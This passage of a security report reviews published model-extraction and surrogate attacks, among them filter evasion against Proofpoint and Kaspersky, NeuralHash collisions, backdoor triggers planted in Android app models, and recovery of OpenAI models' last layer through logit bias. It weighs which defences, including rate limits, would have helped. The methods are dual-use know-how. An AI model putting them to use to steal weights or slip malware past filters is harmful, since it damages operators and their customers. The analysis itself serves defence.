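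NeuralHash computes 96 numbers from a picture and records only whether each is positive or negative, which gives the picture's fingerprint. An attacker with the network can use its gradient to change a picture until its fingerprint matches a chosen one. Guessing at random would take about 2^96 tries, or 8 followed by 28 zeros. The same method can alter a forbidden picture just enough that its fingerprint no longer matches.

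Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one, and that a collision alone would not get anyone reported. An account would need about 30 matches before Apple looked at it. A second fingerprinting method, kept on Apple's own servers, would then recheck the pictures before a human reviewed them. These checks were a reasonable answer to collisions meant to frame someone, but they didn't help against altered pictures that escaped the first match, because those would never have reached the second check.

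Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 after widespread objections over privacy and dropped it in December 2022. The system never went live, so nobody queried it or found out how well the private checks would have worked.

Extracting models from Android apps is simple. MITRE describes researchers who searched the Google Play store for apps containing neural networks and unpacked those apps with a standard tool. They used the copied models for a different attack, adding a hidden trigger that makes a model give an answer the attacker chooses. The attacker has to get the altered app onto the victim's phone, but doesn't need to query a server.

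Some products keep only part of the system on the device. Kaspersky's antivirus software measured features of a file on the customer's computer and sent them to a detector in the cloud. Researchers reverse-engineered the local part to learn which features mattered, then scanned a collection of harmful and harmless files and trained a surrogate on the detector's verdicts. Most of the malware they altered using the surrogate's gradient got past the real detector. MITRE's account doesn't give the number of scans. A tight limit on scans would have slowed the researchers, but antivirus software routinely scans thousands of files for honest customers too.

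### Proofpoint's email filter

Proofpoint sells software that filters companies' email. In 2019, Will Pearce and Nick Landers found that the filter wrote its scores into message headers, the technical lines that most people never read. Pearce and Landers used those scores to build a surrogate, a model that imitates the filter.

1. They sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores, which generally ranged from 1 to 999, with higher scores for safer messages.
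2. They trained a small neural network to predict the score from the words in a message, ignoring their order.
3. They searched the surrogate for influential words. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" helped a message, while "software", "99" and "unsub" hurt it.
4. They used what they had learned to write malicious emails, which got better scores from the real filter.

MITRE says only that they sent "many emails" and doesn't say over what period. A limit on this first step could have slowed them. But Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) describes how an outsider could see the scores without an account. If a message went to an address that didn't exist, the customer's own mail server could bounce it back with the scores attached. An attacker could therefore send each email from a different address, and a limit per sender would achieve little.

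Proofpoint rated the problem's severity 3.7 out of 10. It said that the engine detected only spam, that the engine's score was intermediate and didn't directly decide anything, and that the spam rules were updated every five minutes. Most customers also used a newer engine that adapted to each recipient. These are fair points, since a surrogate goes out of date when the target changes, and a better intermediate score doesn't prove that a message would arrive. MITRE nevertheless counts the attack as a successful bypass. The frequent rule updates might also leave the effect of a word like "calculation" unchanged.

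Proofpoint advised rejecting mail for nonexistent addresses and, optionally, no longer adding scores to headers, but it did not recommend rate limits. Removing the scores is probably the better fix, because an attacker who could see only whether a message arrived might need up to ten times as many emails to learn the same amount.

The code was public before the fix came. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, describe the code as a tool for stealing scored datasets and building a "copy-cat model". An attacker who downloaded it could skip most of the work of building a surrogate, and one who obtained the finished surrogate could also avoid sending the emails.

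### Surrogates that needed fewer answers

MITRE records a successful attack on commercial translation services. Researchers learned from published papers what data and designs the services used, gathered similar ones, and trained a surrogate on translations from the live services. Inputs prepared on the surrogate then made the real services drop sentences, mistranslate words and produce vulgar language. The attack worked even though RAND expects extraction to be harder when a model's outputs are complex, and a translated sentence is much more complex than a spam score. MITRE doesn't say how many translations the researchers used, but their knowledge of the design probably reduced the number.

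A red team attacking a commercial face identification service first queried the live system to learn whom it could recognise. The team trained a surrogate model on public data, not on the service's answers, and used it to design a pattern. They printed the pattern and placed it in front of a camera, and the service mistook one person for another. A rate limit on the team's account could have slowed only the initial queries, because the printed pattern reached the service through the system's own camera.

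Researchers rebuilt GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, without using any of its answers. They recreated its training data from OpenAI's public description, adapted the code of a similar model called Grover, and trained a replica on cloud computers available to them as academics. The replica performed about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. Nobody reported using it to attack GPT-2.

### Recovering one layer of a production model

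In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used an ordinary customer account to recover actual weights from models including OpenAI's small ada and babbage.

A language model's last layer turns d internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = W × h

Here h is the list of d internal numbers, W is the table of weights in the last layer, and z is the list of scores. Ada's vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, and the attack showed that d was 1,024. Each prompt gives a different z, but every z is a mixture of the same 1,024 columns of W. If an attacker collects the scores for more than 1,024 prompts, only 1,024 of the lists will be independent. The attacker can find d by counting the independent lists, and the same calculation recovers W, except for an unknown linear transformation.

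OpenAI's service returned scores for only the top five tokens, but it let customers add a bias to any token to make the model use it more or less often. The attackers pushed a few tokens at a time into the top five by giving them a large bias, then read their scores and subtracted the bias. If each query reveals four new scores, a full list of scores for every token takes about 12,600 queries, and 1,024 such lists take about 13 million.

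At 60 queries a minute, the attack would take 149 days on one account, or a day and a half on 100 accounts, so a rate limit would considerably slow an attacker with few accounts. Price was not much of a barrier, because the queries were so short that recovering the layer cost less than $20 for each of the two models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much larger model, the researchers confirmed the size of the layer and estimated that recovering it would cost under $2,000.

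They told the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The defences the researchers had proposed included stopping customers from combining biases with scores. They also suggested limiting the number of biased queries for each prompt, but saw serious drawbacks. The operator would have to remember every prompt and pool the counts across all users, much as Blacklight does with images.

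An attacker who has only the recovered layer can't run a copy of the model or test a jailbreak on it.

### Which of these attacks a rate limit would have slowed

| Case | Live queries to get the copy | Live queries to use it | Effect of a rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft device product | None | Not recorded | Almost none |
| Azure | None | Not recorded | Could delay the final checks |
| Fireworks AI | None | No use reported | None on the theft |
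| NeuralHash | None | None, as the system never launched | None |
| Proofpoint | "Many emails" | Not recorded | Could slow the collection of scores |
| Translation services | Not recorded | Not recorded | Could slow the collection of translations |
| Last layer of ada | About 13 million, on the estimate above | Not a usable copy | Substantial on one account |

A rate limit could have helped where the attacker had to learn the model from its answers, but even there the operators mostly had better options. Proofpoint could remove the scores from its output, and OpenAI could stop logit biases from revealing its model's scores, without slowing honest customers. When attackers get the model's files from a download, a phone or a break-in, the useful controls are those that protect the files.

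These cases probably give a poor idea of how often copies get out. Most come from researchers and red teams, whose job is to publish. A criminal who steals weights has good reason to keep quiet, and the victim may not notice the theft because the original file is still there. If someone later uses the copy to prepare an attack, the operator may see only a single unusual input. The published cases also seldom include the number of queries, perhaps because nobody was trying to stop the researchers and red teams.

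The shortage of known criminal cases could also mean that criminals rarely bother to prepare attacks on stolen weights. Stolen keys are easy to sell, public jailbreaks still work on many models, and an open-weight model without safeguards may do everything a criminal wants. Using stolen weights to prepare an attack makes most sense when the target is a well-defended service, and an attacker who succeeded there would have the most to lose by revealing it.
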